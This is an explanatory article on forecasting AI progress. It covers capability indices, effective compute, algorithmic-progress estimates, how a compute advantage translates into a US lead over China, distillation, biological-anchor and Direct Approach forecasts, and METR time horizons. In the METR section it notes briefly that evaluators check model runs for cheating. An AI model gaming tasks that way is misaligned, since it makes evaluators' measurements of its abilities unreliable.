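Epoch AI rescales the results so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024) scores 130 and GPT-5 (2025) scores 150. These models score 1.81 and 2.65 on the original scale, so one original unit is about 24 points. Only differences between scores are meaningful. GPT-5 nano, with an ECI of 138.8, solved 8% of a set of FrontierMath problems, while GPT-5 mini, with an ECI of 142.0, solved 19% of the same problems and 78% of those on an easier mathematics test.

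A single number such as the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is a simplification. The evidence for using one is that models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others. Epoch AI found an average rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks, where 1 would mean that two benchmarks put the models in exactly the same order. The median correlation between a benchmark and the ECI was 0.90, but this is weaker evidence because the benchmarks are part of the index. Some models don't fit the pattern as well. Anthropic's Claude models, for example, do better on a major coding benchmark than their overall capability predicts, and worse on one that involves images.

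The ECI's benchmarks lean towards mathematics and reasoning, and developers can train for particular tests, so a high score does not guarantee useful work. In November 2026, Epoch AI tried six models, including the two with the highest ECI scores, on real tasks from its office, and none met the standard it expects of an employee.

The same month, *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Álvarez and Barry, 2026) replaced the original fitting method to get better-justified uncertainty estimates and direct comparisons between models. The original method gave one best value for each model, with only a rough estimate of its error. A Bayesian method starts with a range of plausible values for every unknown and narrows it as data comes in. The result is a probability for each possible capability level, from which one can also calculate the probability that one model is better than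 another.

Uncertainty matters most for the best models, because they get nearly everything right on many benchmarks. In the toy calculation in *a benchmark is a sensor*, a score of 50% on the hardest FrontierMath problems implies an ECI of 161.6 ± 0.75, while a score of 95% implies 176 ± 4. A perfect score gives no finite estimate, because the logistic curve reaches 100% only at infinite capability. Analysts can avoid this by "clipping" perfect scores to slightly less than 100%, but the estimate then depends on the cutoff they choose. On a benchmark with a slope of 1, a score of 99.9% implies 2.3 more units of capability than a score of 99%, which is over 50 ECI points. Tim H (2026), in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*, reports that this choice affects the new index.

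### Effective compute

Better methods let developers reach the same capability with less compute. To combine this with the growth in compute itself, researchers use effective compute:

effective compute = training compute × gain from algorithmic progress since a base year

If today's methods need a tenth of the compute that 2023 methods needed for the same result, a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP today equals 10²⁷ effective FLOP, with 2023 as the baseline.

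Hernandez and Brown applied the idea in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) by tracking how much compute it took to match AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. The compute needed fell 44-fold by 2019, or by a factor of about 1.7 a year. They judged this similar to the effect of Moore's law on hardware.

For language models, Ho and colleagues estimated the gain from ECI-style scores. They assumed that

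m = k × ln C + q

Here m is a model's capability, ln C the natural logarithm of its training compute, k how much capability rises with ln C, and q the quality of the model's algorithms. They measured k by comparing models of different sizes that the same developer had trained with the same methods and training data. They had enough data for three such families, Meta's LLaMA, LLaMA 2 and LLaMA 3.1, and the average k was 0.168. They then calculated q for every model with known compute and found that q rose by 0.297 a year among the leading models.

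A developer can use a rise in q either to get a better model or to save compute. The compute needed for a fixed capability falls each year by a factor of

e^(0.297/0.168) ≈ 6

The estimate of algorithmic progress depends heavily on k. When k is lower, compute adds less capability, so better algorithms have to account for more of the observed improvement. LLaMA 2 has the highest k, at 0.20, which gives an estimate of 4 times a year, and LLaMA 3.1 has the lowest, at 0.12, which gives 20 times a year. Across the three model families, the uncertainty ranges from 1 (no progress) to 50 times a year.

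### Why the estimates disagree

The most widely used figure, about 3 times a year, comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), another paper by Ho, with Besiroglu and others. They studied hundreds of models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the compute needed for a given performance halved every eight months, for a total gain of about 22,000 times. Their data covers only pretraining, leaving out reinforcement learning and other later stages of training, which is one reason to expect a higher figure for recent models.

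A researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that works on the risks of AI, produced a much higher estimate in December 2025. For each of a series of scores on a composite index, he found the model that had reached it with the least training compute by each date. The median requirement fell 16-fold a year, and a weighted average fell about 60-fold.

This is catch-up progress, meaning how quickly the compute needed to match an existing capability falls. Catching up is easier than extending the frontier, because a later developer knows that the goal is possible and can train on a stronger model's outputs. So even if the 60-fold figure is correct, it doesn't imply that the best models are gaining as much. The figure is also very noisy, since the rates for individual scores range from 2 to nearly 30,000 times a year, and the highest is based on about seven months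 of data. Later developers may also have trained more specifically for the benchmarks, and reasoning models shift some of their compute from training to use. His overall guess for the following year was 20 times, with an 80% range of 2 to 200. One critic of the method still expected the compute needed for one score to fall about 13-fold in a year, so the case for fast catch-up doesn't rest on this calculation alone.

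Gundlach and colleagues raise a more basic problem. They tried to find which inventions had produced the 22,000-fold gain by removing improvements from a small modern model one at a time. Most contributed less than a factor of 2. All the changes they tested, including the switch from an older type of network called an LSTM to the transformer, gave a combined gain of 7.9 times. Multiplying the separate gains would have given 21.7, so some of the improvements overlap. Even with generous allowances for better data and other things they didn't test, the total at small scale was under 100.

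Their explanation is that the transformer's advantage grows with compute. To reach a fairly high loss, an LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a transformer, but for a lower loss it needed 29 times as much. Extending the two curves to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, a typical size for notable models in 2023, gives:

| Change | Gain at 2023 scale |
|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer | 352× |
| Kaplan's advice to Chinchilla's | 3.7× |
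| Improvements that help equally at every scale | 2.6× |
| Total | about 3,360× |

That is 2.1 times a year, and within a factor of 6.5 of the 2024 estimate. But the extrapolation goes far beyond the experiments, whose largest transformer had 29 million parameters, and a small error in the slope of either curve would change the 352 figure considerably. The result also stops at 2023. The evidence that the advantage grows with scale is stronger than the evidence for any particular number.

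If they are right, algorithmic progress has no single rate. A decade of new methods gave a researcher with 10¹⁶ FLOP perhaps a 20-fold gain, and a leading laboratory a gain of thousands of times. The measured rate also depends on the baseline. Compared with LSTMs, a series of ever larger transformers with one later improvement, mixture of experts, would show algorithmic progress of 63% a year. The same models would show no progress when compared with ordinary transformers, because their advantage would stay constant at 2 times.

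Erdil and colleagues use effective compute as a practical simplification in *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, though they accept that it ignores both scale and the difference between catching up and extending the frontier. The simplification is reasonable for a leading developer whose compute is growing along the usual trend. It is much less reliable for a small developer, or if compute stops growing, because some algorithmic gains would then stop as well.

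### What ten times more compute buys

Since April 2024, the highest ECI score has risen by about 15 points a year. Suppose capability rises by the same number of points for every tenfold increase in effective compute. If training compute grows g times a year and algorithms improve h times a year, then

points per tenfold increase = 15 / log₁₀(g × h)

For g, Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the training compute of notable models grew by a factor of 4.1 a year. With algorithms improving by a factor of 3 a year, effective compute grows by a factor of 12.3. The base-10 logarithm of 12.3 is 1.09, so ten times more compute adds 15/1.09, or about 13.8, points.

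| Algorithmic gain per year (h) | Growth in effective compute | Points from ten times more compute | Points per year due to training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1× (none) | 4.1× | 24.5 | 15.0 |
| 2.1× | 8.6× | 16.0 | 9.8 |
| 3× | 12.3× | 13.8 | 8.4 |
| 6× | 24.6× | 10.8 | 6.6 |
| 16× | 66× | 8.3 | 5.1 |
| 60× | 246× | 6.3 | 3.8 |

The faster algorithms improve, the fewer points each tenfold increase in compute adds, because the same 15 points are spread over more growth. The last two rows use catch-up rates and probably overstate progress among the leading models. If algorithms improve by a factor of 3 to 6 a year, a tenfold increase in compute adds roughly 11 to 14 points, somewhat more than half the distance from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5. The growth rate of compute has a smaller effect. If compute grew by only a factor of 3 a year, the figure for sixfold algorithmic improvement would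 rise from 10.8 to 11.9.

The calculation does not count inference compute separately, so the part of the 15 points that came from longer reasoning at inference is attributed to training compute or to algorithms. The calculation also uses a recent trend. Ho and colleagues found that capability rose almost twice as fast after April 2024 as before, but their test for such changes also detected an acceleration in 38% of simulated histories that had none. Using a slower, longer-term trend would lower every figure in the third column.

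### Rich laboratories have more of everything

Developers with a lot of compute also tend to have excellent researchers, good data and money for experiments, so a chart of capability against compute would slope upwards even if compute did very little. The table's top row shows how much this could exaggerate the effect of compute, since its 24.5 points include gains from everything else that improved over the year.

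The LLaMA families are the best available evidence on this. Within each family, the company, algorithms and data are the same, and the larger models are still more capable. With k at 0.168, ten times more compute adds 0.168 × ln 10, or 0.39 units, which is about 9 ECI points. The lowest and highest values of k give about 7 and 11 points. So compute has a substantial effect of its own, but well under half of what the simple correlation suggests. This agrees with the row for 6 times a year, but it isn't independent confirmation, because the estimate of 6 came from the same k.

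The sample is still small, with twelve models from one company, all from before the switch to reasoning models. Models within a family also differ mainly in size and are trained on similar amounts of text. The scaling law implies that a developer who increased both would get more from the same compute, so 9 points may be too low.

In scaling experiments, researchers decide how much compute each model gets. When one team trains the same kind of model with more compute, the loss falls, and differences in talent or wealth can't explain why. But these experiments measure loss, and most use models far smaller than the leading ones.

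The same confusion affects estimates of algorithmic progress. New methods and bigger budgets arrived together, so a statistical model can easily misattribute the effect of one to the other. Whitfill argued in 2025 that correcting for this might cut the 22,000-fold gain by about a factor of ten. That would mean algorithms contributed less and each tenfold increase in compute contributed more. LLaMA 3.1's low k is evidence for the opposite, and Ho and colleagues couldn't explain why it differs from the two earlier families.

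## How a compute advantage turns into a lead

If capability rises with effective compute, a developer with more compute than its rivals should have a better model at any date. Forecasters usually express this advantage as a lead in months, meaning how long ago the developer had the capability that its follower has now. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* quotes Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, arguing that US companies can slow down only by as much as they are ahead of China, so the size of the lead also matters for policy.

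### The lead formula

Suppose the leader has R times as much compute as the follower, and effective compute grows by a factor of g a year for both. Here g covers better algorithms as well as more compute. The follower's effective compute today is 1/R of the leader's. Going back T years divides the leader's own figure by g^T, so the leader was where the follower is now T years ago, where

g^T = R

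Taking logarithms of both sides gives

lead in years = ln R / ln g

With R = 16 and g = 13, the lead is 2.77/2.56 = 1.08 years, or about 13 months. A g of 13 is close to the recent trend, which is about 12.3 if algorithms improve threefold a year. The table gives the lead in months for other values.

| Compute ratio (R) | g = 5 | g = 13 | g = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 15 | 9 | 7 |
| 10 | 17 | 11 | 8 |
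| 16 | 21 | 13 | 10 |
| 100 | 34 | 22 | 16 |

The United States has received roughly seven times as much AI compute as China since 2022, according to the customs estimate. The ratio between individual developers may be much higher. eWeek's *China’s AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US* reports that Lin Junyang, the technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, put the US laboratories' compute advantage at 10 to 100 times. The lead depends on the logarithm of the compute ratio R, so even large errors in R change it only moderately. At g = 13, doubling R adds 3.2 months to the lead, whether R goes from 8 to 16 or from 50 to 100.

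Faster progress shortens a lead in months but not in ECI points, because the follower gains the same number of points sooner. At the recent rate of 15 points a year, a 13-month lead is about 16 points. If g rose to 30 and each tenfold increase in effective compute still added as many points as before, capability would rise by about 20 points a year. The lead would fall to 10 months, but the follower would still be about 16 points behind.

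### When the assumptions fail

The formula assumes that growth is steady and that both developers have the same algorithms and spend the same fraction of their compute on training.

The last of these is the least troublesome. If the leader used 60% of its compute to develop models, because it had many customers to serve, and the follower used 80%, the leader's advantage in development compute would be 12-fold instead of 16-fold, and its lead would be 11.6 months instead of 13. How a country divides its compute among its companies can matter more. If the leading country split its compute evenly among five developers while the follower put everything into one, a 16-fold national advantage would give each of the five only a 3.2-fold advantage and a lead of 5.4 months.

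Algorithms take time to spread. If the follower learns each new method d years late, and algorithms improve by a factor of h a year, then

lead in years = (ln R + d × ln h) / ln g

With h = 3 and g = 13, a six-month delay adds 2.6 months to the lead.

Developers also get different results from the same compute for reasons other than delay. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) estimates that some developers need up to 61 times as much compute as others to reach the same capability. A difference that large would more than cancel a 16-fold compute advantage, but it is the largest in the study, and the gap between a leader and its closest follower is usually smaller. The same study attributes progress at the frontier mostly to compute, which grew nearly 5,000-fold, while algorithmic improvements shared among developers contributed a factor of 7.5. Even so, a model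 trained with much more compute can be less capable than a rival. Epoch AI's estimates, which are speculative, put training compute at 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP for xAI's Grok 4 and 6.6 × 10²⁵ for GPT-5, yet GPT-5, released a month later, scored 150.0 on the ECI and Grok 4 scored 147.4.

If growth isn't steady, the lead depends on whether one looks back or forward. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 uses a forward-looking measure, describing the gap as the time one country takes to develop the same capabilities as another. Suppose R is 16 and the follower stops getting new chips, so that its effective compute grows only threefold a year through better algorithms, while the leader's still grows 13-fold. At the start, the leader would have passed the follower's present level 13 months earlier, but the follower would need 30 months to reach the leader's present level. After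 a year, the backward-looking lead would have grown to 20 months. A leader could also pull away without any change in chip supply if its AI systems sped up its research.

### An estimate for the United States and China

The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, estimates that the top US laboratories have roughly 16 times as much compute as the Chinese ones, counting what the Chinese laboratories rent abroad, according to ChinaTalk, a newsletter on China and technology. Based on how capability has risen with compute in the past, IFP expects this gap alone to give the US a lead of about 13 months. It estimates that Chinese companies recover about 6.5 of those months through distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one.

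The formula gives the same 13 months when g is 13, so IFP's estimate amounts to assuming that effective compute keeps growing at its recent rate. Since ln 4 is half of ln 16, the halving of the lead that IFP attributes to distillation is equivalent to cutting the compute ratio from 16 to 4. Distillation would have to make each unit of Chinese compute worth four times as much. IFP calibrated this effect on scarce evidence, including DeepSeek's experiments with distilling its reasoning model, R1.

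A separate IFP report on the automation of AI research puts the US compute advantage at tenfold and the US lead at about 8 months, and says that countering distillation could add about 7 more. The total of 15 months is hard to reconcile with the formula, which gives 11 months for a tenfold advantage at g = 13 and would give 15 only if effective compute grew 6.3-fold a year. The 7 months come from a US industry estimate, and US developers have an interest in a high estimate because they want the government's help against distillation.

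The same report argues that tighter export controls could raise the compute advantage to well over 100-fold, adding several months to the lead. By the formula, raising the advantage from 10-fold to 100-fold would add about 11 months, but only once the ratio has settled at its new level, which would take time.

### The measured gap

Since 2023, every model at the top of the ECI has come from the United States. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, ranging from four to 14, in data through the end of 2025.

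On 6 November 2025, the Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K2 Thinking, which scored 145.1 on the ECI. The first US model to pass that score was OpenAI's o3, released on 16 April, so Kimi was just under seven months behind. Training Kimi took about 4.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a sixteenth of the estimate for GPT-5, which was then near the top of the index. For that ratio and the usual growth rate, the formula gives a lag of 13 months.

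However, Kimi's score is uncertain, with a range from 142.8 to 147.0. If the true value were at the top of that range, Grok 4 would have been the first US model to beat it, and the lag would be only four months. The lag would be ten and a half months if it were counted from OpenAI's announcement of o3 in December 2024 rather than from the model's release four months later.

The newsletter ChinaTalk argues that dating models by their public release understates the US lead. OpenAI and Anthropic often use their best models internally for months before releasing them, while Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly. The newsletter's author therefore adds two months to the lead, bringing it to about nine months. The size of the adjustment is a personal estimate, but it is probably right to adjust upward.

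Estimates from 2026 of how far Chinese AI models trail American ones mostly fall between four and eight months. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* puts the gap at six and a half months across dozens of tests, while IFP uses eight months. According to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, Epoch AI placed GLM 5.3, from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, six to seven months behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5.

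Researchers also measure the gap between closed models and open-weight models, whose parameters anybody can download. This gap overlaps with the one between US and Chinese models because many of the best open-weight models are Chinese. Epoch AI has found an average lag of four months since January 2026. NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found leading open-weight models matched closed ones released four to seven months earlier, down from six to ten months for most of 2025.

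Epoch AI's four-month lag corresponds to an average gap of 8 ECI points, although progress of 15 points a year would imply a gap of only 5. One likely reason is that progress comes in jumps. Twelve days after Kimi K2 Thinking came out, Google's Gemini 3 Pro raised the top US score from 150.3 to 154.0. This widened Kimi's gap to the best model from 5 points to 9, even though o3 had passed Kimi's score only seven months earlier. The distance between the same two models can therefore look quite different in months than in points.

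Overall, the gap is clearly smaller than the 13 months that compute alone would imply. At g = 13, a seven-month lag corresponds to a 4.5-fold advantage in effective compute, and a nine-month lag to a 7-fold advantage. If the real compute ratio is 16, Chinese developers must be getting 2.3 to 3.6 times as much capability from each unit of compute.

### How followers make up for less compute

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) looks at how developers with less compute might keep up with the leaders. In 2025, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as two Chinese competitors, MiniMax and Zhipu AI, combined. A developer that is behind can invent better methods, copy the leaders' methods, or train on the outputs of the leaders' models. Any of these narrows the gap only if it helps the follower more than the leader, because a method that doubles everyone's efficiency leaves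 a tenfold advantage unchanged.

**Inventing better methods** is the only approach of the three that could take a follower past the leader. A shortage of compute gives companies a reason to try risky ideas that save it, and DeepSeek has produced several. But testing ideas also takes compute, and most of the compute at AI companies goes into experiments. The leaders can also pay researchers more. Early-career researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, after adjusting for the cost of living. The transformer, scaling laws and reasoning models all came from Google or OpenAI. Epoch AI thinks leaders are more likely than followers to innovate faster.

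AI developers **copy each other's methods**. Within seven months of AlphaFold 2's debut, a small academic team built a similar program, RoseTTAFold, knowing only the outline of AlphaFold 2's design. RoseTTAFold scored about 80% on a standard measure of accuracy, compared with about 90% for AlphaFold 2. After OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, several companies released their own within months. One of these, DeepSeek-R1, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, compared with a very rough guess of 4 × 10²⁵ for o1.

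Copying has limits. A follower who understood a new method on the day of its release would still need perhaps three months for a training run, during which the leader would keep improving. MiniMax and Zhipu AI use much more compute on experiments than on final training runs, so they evidently can't get everything they need from others. The leaders can copy as well, especially from companies that publish their methods and release their models. Research on other industries suggests that a company's market value rises by 2% to 3% when companies working on similar technologies raise their research spending by 10%. Epoch AI takes this as a sign that such spillovers are too weak to offset a tenfold disadvantage, although the research didn't measure compute.

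Followers can also save money by waiting, even without copying ideas. ChinaTalk points out that leading laboratories pay high prices for new datasets and training environments, which suppliers later sell more widely for far less. A follower that waits a few months can buy the same material and spend the savings on something else. ChinaTalk therefore suggests that following close behind is probably worth more than the 6.5 months that IFP attributes to distillation.

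### Distillation

Strictly speaking, distillation means training a small model to match the probabilities that a larger one gives to every possible next token. In the debate about China, as Toner (2026) explained in testimony to the US Senate, the term means prompting a model to produce outputs that can be used to train another.

Distillation saves compute because a follower can train directly on a leading model's answers. Leading developers have no stronger model to learn from, so they now rely on reinforcement learning, a process of trial and error that uses a lot of compute. Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* reports that US companies spend over half their computing resources on such techniques, up from a twentieth in early 2024. CNAS (2026), an American think tank, adds that the leader's hardware generates the training data, which leaves the follower's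 chips free for other work, and that once one Chinese developer has distilled the leader's model, others can distil that developer's model.

DeepSeek tested distillation by using R1 to train several smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family on about 800,000 examples, or roughly 4 billion tokens. The scores are for two mathematics tests, AIME and MATH, and for GPQA, a set of difficult science questions.

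| Model | Parameters used per token | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Distilled Qwen, 32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Distilled Qwen, 7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Distilled Qwen, 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

Epoch AI calculates that distillation reduced the pretraining compute needed for a given score several-fold on GPQA, and by a factor of hundreds or more on MATH. This difference suggests that results on one test are a poor guide to the general effect. Broader comparisons give smaller gains. Olmo 3, an open model, outperformed the best open models of its size on several benchmarks after training on a sixth as many tokens. Distillation was only one part of its training recipe, so it contributed at most a factor of six.

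Epoch AI concludes, with little confidence, that distillation can narrow a compute gap several times over but probably can't close a tenfold one. At g = 13, a twofold gain would be worth 3.2 months, a fourfold gain 6.5 and a sixfold gain 8.4. IFP's figure is within this range, but the evidence could equally support a figure half as large. Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft holds a view similar to IFP's. According to Hindustan Times, he estimates that without distillation the gap, which researchers put at three to six months, could almost double.

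Chinese companies have collected enough data for an effect of this kind. Toner cites a report in which Anthropic attributed over 16 million interactions, through more than 24,000 accounts, to DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, with at least 10 million from MiniMax alone. If each interaction used 10,000 tokens, as the AI researcher Nathan Lambert guesses, MiniMax's 10 million would come to 100 billion tokens, 25 times as much as DeepSeek used in its experiment. In a later report, Anthropic counted over 180 million messages from five companies in five months. These counts come from the company whose models were being copied, and they don't measure how much the other companies' models improved.

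Lambert accepts that 100 billion tokens could noticeably improve the later stages of a model's training, but doubts that distillation explains how Chinese models learned to reason. According to Epoch AI's account of his argument, to reason well across many kinds of problem, a model usually has to learn from its own attempts through large-scale reinforcement learning. A Chinese developer would still have to build the training environments and pay for the compute. *AI Distillation Attacks*, from the American think tank IAPS, notes that a stronger model's outputs can interact unpredictably with what the student model has already learned, and don't always improve the student. Chan likewise argued, in testimony to a US House committee, that distillation doesn't fully explain the progress of Chinese laboratories.

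The results for the smallest Qwen models show that the size of the follower's model also matters. IFP infers that the less compute China has, the less it can gain from distillation. If so, distillation is not a fixed fourfold bonus, and a larger compute ratio would lengthen the lead by more than the formula implies.

Anthropic's new protections may provide a better test of distillation's effect. The company says they have cut the data its distillers collect by 90% to 99%, although it doesn't expect them to work forever. If distillation removes half of what would otherwise be a 13-month lead, and the protections hold, the measured gap should widen substantially over the next year or so. Tom's Hardware mentions an estimate of nine months. But the US government has also tightened its rules on renting chips to Chinese companies, so it will be hard to tell which of the two caused any change in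 the gap.

Theft could have a much larger effect than distillation. A follower that stole the parameters of the leader's best model would immediately have that model's capabilities, whatever the value of R, but would still lack the compute to train the next one. *Why America Wins*, by the AI Futures Project, defends a scenario in which China steals both algorithms and finished models but stays three to six months behind through 2028.

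### Access and performance

Better efficiency also affects developers far from the frontier. Pilz, Heim and Brown model performance as a function of investment and distinguish an access effect from a performance effect. The access effect is that a given level of performance gets cheaper, so more actors can afford it. The performance effect is that each actor gets a better model for the same money, which lets the largest investors reach levels nobody had reached before.

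As training becomes more efficient, existing capabilities spread to smaller developers, but the developer with the largest budget still gets new ones first. Suppose three developers can spend $1 billion, $100 million and $10 million on training, and a model that can find serious software flaws costs $100 million. Only the first two can afford it. If efficiency improves tenfold, the price drops to $10 million and all three can. But the same improvement cuts the price of a more dangerous capability from $5 billion to $500 million, which only the largest developer can afford.

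*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* finds that technical progress has its largest effects below the frontier, where developers fit existing capabilities into smaller and cheaper models.

The performance effect weakens if performance has a ceiling. Once the leader's model does a task as well as possible, more efficiency doesn't improve its performance on that task, while the access effect continues to help everyone else. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) describes a theoretical argument of this kind, which compares developers whose spending on training compute grows exponentially with "meek" developers whose spending stays constant. Better chips and algorithms still improve the meek developers' models. The developers with growing budgets get close to the ceiling sooner, but eventually both groups are near enough that their scores hardly change, and the performance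 gap closes even though the compute gap keeps growing.

The scaling law has such a limit, because a model's loss can't fall below E. With Hoffmann and colleagues' exponent of 0.154, a follower with a sixteenth of the leader's compute has 1.53 times as much reducible loss. If the leader's reducible loss is 0.20, the follower's is 0.31, a difference of 0.11. After both increase their effective compute 100-fold, the figures are 0.10 and 0.15, a difference of 0.05. R is still 16, so at constant growth the lead in months hasn't changed.

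Ceilings may also explain why some comparisons show China almost level with the United States. Stanford University's 2026 AI Index put the gap between the best American and Chinese models at 2.7%, compared with a range of 17.5 to 31.6 percentage points in May 2023, according to The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026).

Whether a ceiling matters depends on what people use the models for. Errors add up over a long task, so two models with nearly equal scores on a test of single steps can still perform very differently on work that takes hundreds of steps.

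## Forecasting when AI reaches a given capability

A lead in months measures the gap between two developers, but both could still be a year or thirty years away from a particular capability. To predict when it will arrive, some forecasters estimate how much compute it requires and when someone will be able to afford that much. Others extrapolate the trend in the length of tasks that AI systems can complete.

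### Requirement models

The modeller starts with the training compute that the capability would need with today's methods. Nobody knows this number, so the modeller spreads probability over many possible values. The next step is to project the biggest developer's effective compute from its budget, the price of compute and algorithmic progress. If effective compute grows g times a year, it reaches a given requirement after

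years = log₁₀(requirement ÷ effective compute today) / log₁₀ g

Suppose the largest affordable training run today is 10²⁷ FLOP, and g is 12.3, which is the recent trend if algorithms improve threefold a year. The modeller considers three possible requirements:

| Requirement | Probability | Years until affordable | Chance of having reached it by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁸ FLOP | 30% | 0.9 | 30% |
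| 10³¹ FLOP | 40% | 3.7 | 70% |
| 10³⁴ FLOP | 30% | 6.4 | 100% |

The median forecast is 3.7 years. Each factor of ten in the compute requirement adds 11 months to the forecast, so even a millionfold uncertainty, from 10²⁸ to 10³⁴, moves the date by only five and a half years. Slower growth would spread the dates much further apart.

### Biological anchors

The best-known requirement model is Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), where TAI stands for transformative AI. Ajeya Cotra, then at the foundation Open Philanthropy, used the human brain and its evolution to guess how much compute it would take to train such a system. She weighted six guesses, or anchors:

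| Anchor | What the training compute is based on | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | The computation a brain does while growing up | 5% |
| Short horizon | A brain-sized network that gets feedback within seconds or minutes | 20% |
| Medium horizon | The same, with feedback after hours or days | 30% |
| Long horizon | The same, with feedback after weeks or years | 15% |
| Genome | A network with about as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10% |
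| Evolution | The computation of all nervous systems over evolutionary history | 10% |

Cotra's weights on the anchors add up to 90%. Epoch AI explains that Cotra kept the other 10% for the possibility that every anchor was far too low.

The lifetime anchor is the simplest to calculate. A brain doing the equivalent of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for a billion seconds, about 32 years, performs 10²⁴ FLOP. GPT-4's training run used more than that without transforming the economy. The evolution anchor is about 10⁴¹ FLOP, 10¹⁷ times as much.

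The three horizon anchors estimate training compute by multiplying the operations per second of a brain-sized network by the time each attempt takes to give feedback and by the number of attempts. All else equal, a skill that gives feedback after four months takes a million times as much compute to learn as one that gives feedback after ten seconds. Much of the disagreement about Cotra's forecast was therefore about whether an AI has to practise long projects or can combine skills learned on short ones.

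Her median date was in the early 2050s. In 2022 she moved it to about 2040 and raised her probability for 2036 from 15% to 35%. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* credits the report with predicting the current boom and getting the importance of scale right, but concludes that a date around the 2050s is no longer plausible.

Algorithmic progress accounts for much of the error. Cotra assumed that the compute needed for a given result would halve every two to three years, which is about a 16-fold gain in a decade. The later estimate for language models, a halving every eight months, implies a gain of more than 30,000-fold over the same period. This difference alone changes the estimated compute requirement by a factor of more than 1,000.

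Holden Karnofsky, then Cotra's colleague, called the method the best available for estimating when transformative AI would arrive, but argued on his blog, Cold Takes, that it was better at setting bounds than at picking a year. That seems right in hindsight, because the anchors span so many factors of ten that the median depends mostly on their weights, which Cotra had to choose by judgement.

### The Direct Approach

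In 2023 Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI tried to estimate the computing requirement from a scaling law instead of from biology, a method they called the Direct Approach. If a judge has to read thousands of words to tell a model's writing from a human expert's, the model could presumably do the expert's written work, at least up to that length.

The scaling law predicts how long the judge would need. A model's reducible loss, L − E, is also the average evidence per token that an ideal judge gets about whether a text came from the model. To reach odds of 10 to 1, the judge needs about

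k = ln 10 / (L − E)

tokens. Chinchilla's reducible loss was about 0.25, so an ideal judge would need only nine tokens. People are much worse at this, so Barnett and Besiroglu multiply k by a slowdown factor.

If the slowdown factor is 50 and the task is a research paper of 10,000 tokens, L − E has to fall to 0.0115, which requires about 3 × 10³² FLOP with Hoffmann and colleagues' exponent of 0.154. If the factor is 500, the requirement is only about 10²⁶ FLOP, less than Epoch AI's estimate of Grok 4's training compute. A tenfold change in the slowdown factor, which nobody has measured well, changes the compute requirement about three-millionfold because loss falls slowly with compute.

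Barnett and Besiroglu treat the result as an upper bound, because an AI might do good research without being able to pass for a human author. The method also predates reasoning models, and the loss doesn't capture the reinforcement learning used to train them.

### Time horizons

METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems, measures the length of the tasks a model can complete. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, which is how long skilled humans take to do tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. OpenAI's o3 had a 50% time horizon of about 110 minutes.

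METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. METR pays professionals with about five years' experience to attempt tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and takes the geometric mean of their successful times. It then runs a model six times on each task and checks the runs for cheating. Finally, it fits a logistic curve to the results, which one can write as

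P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here t is the time a human needs to complete the task, h is the 50% horizon, and b sets how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the model succeeds half the time.

The curve also gives horizons for other success rates. Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from early 2026, had a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours and an 80% horizon of about 4 hours. If the 50% horizon were exactly 16 hours, b would be 1, and the model would complete 95% of tasks that take a human 50 minutes and 99% of those that take ten minutes. METR hasn't measured the 99% horizon, which would require many more very short tasks. Marcus's main objection to the chart, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, is that people can't depend on a system that fails half the time.

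A model with a 50% horizon of two hours succeeds about half the time on average across two-hour tasks, but its chance of success varies from task to task. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. The horizon is based on how long the tasks take people, and models usually finish them several times faster.

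### How fast horizons double

The 2025 paper found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and possibly faster since 2024. METR (2026) re-estimated the trend in January with a larger set of tasks, and the estimated doubling time depended heavily on the starting date. The last column below shows how long horizons would take to grow from a work week (40 hours) to a work year (2,000 hours).

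| Trend | Doubling time | Growth per year | Week to year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 3.6× | 3.0 years |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9× | 2.0 years |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 17× | 1.4 years |
| November 2026 update | 3.6 months | 10× | 1.7 years |

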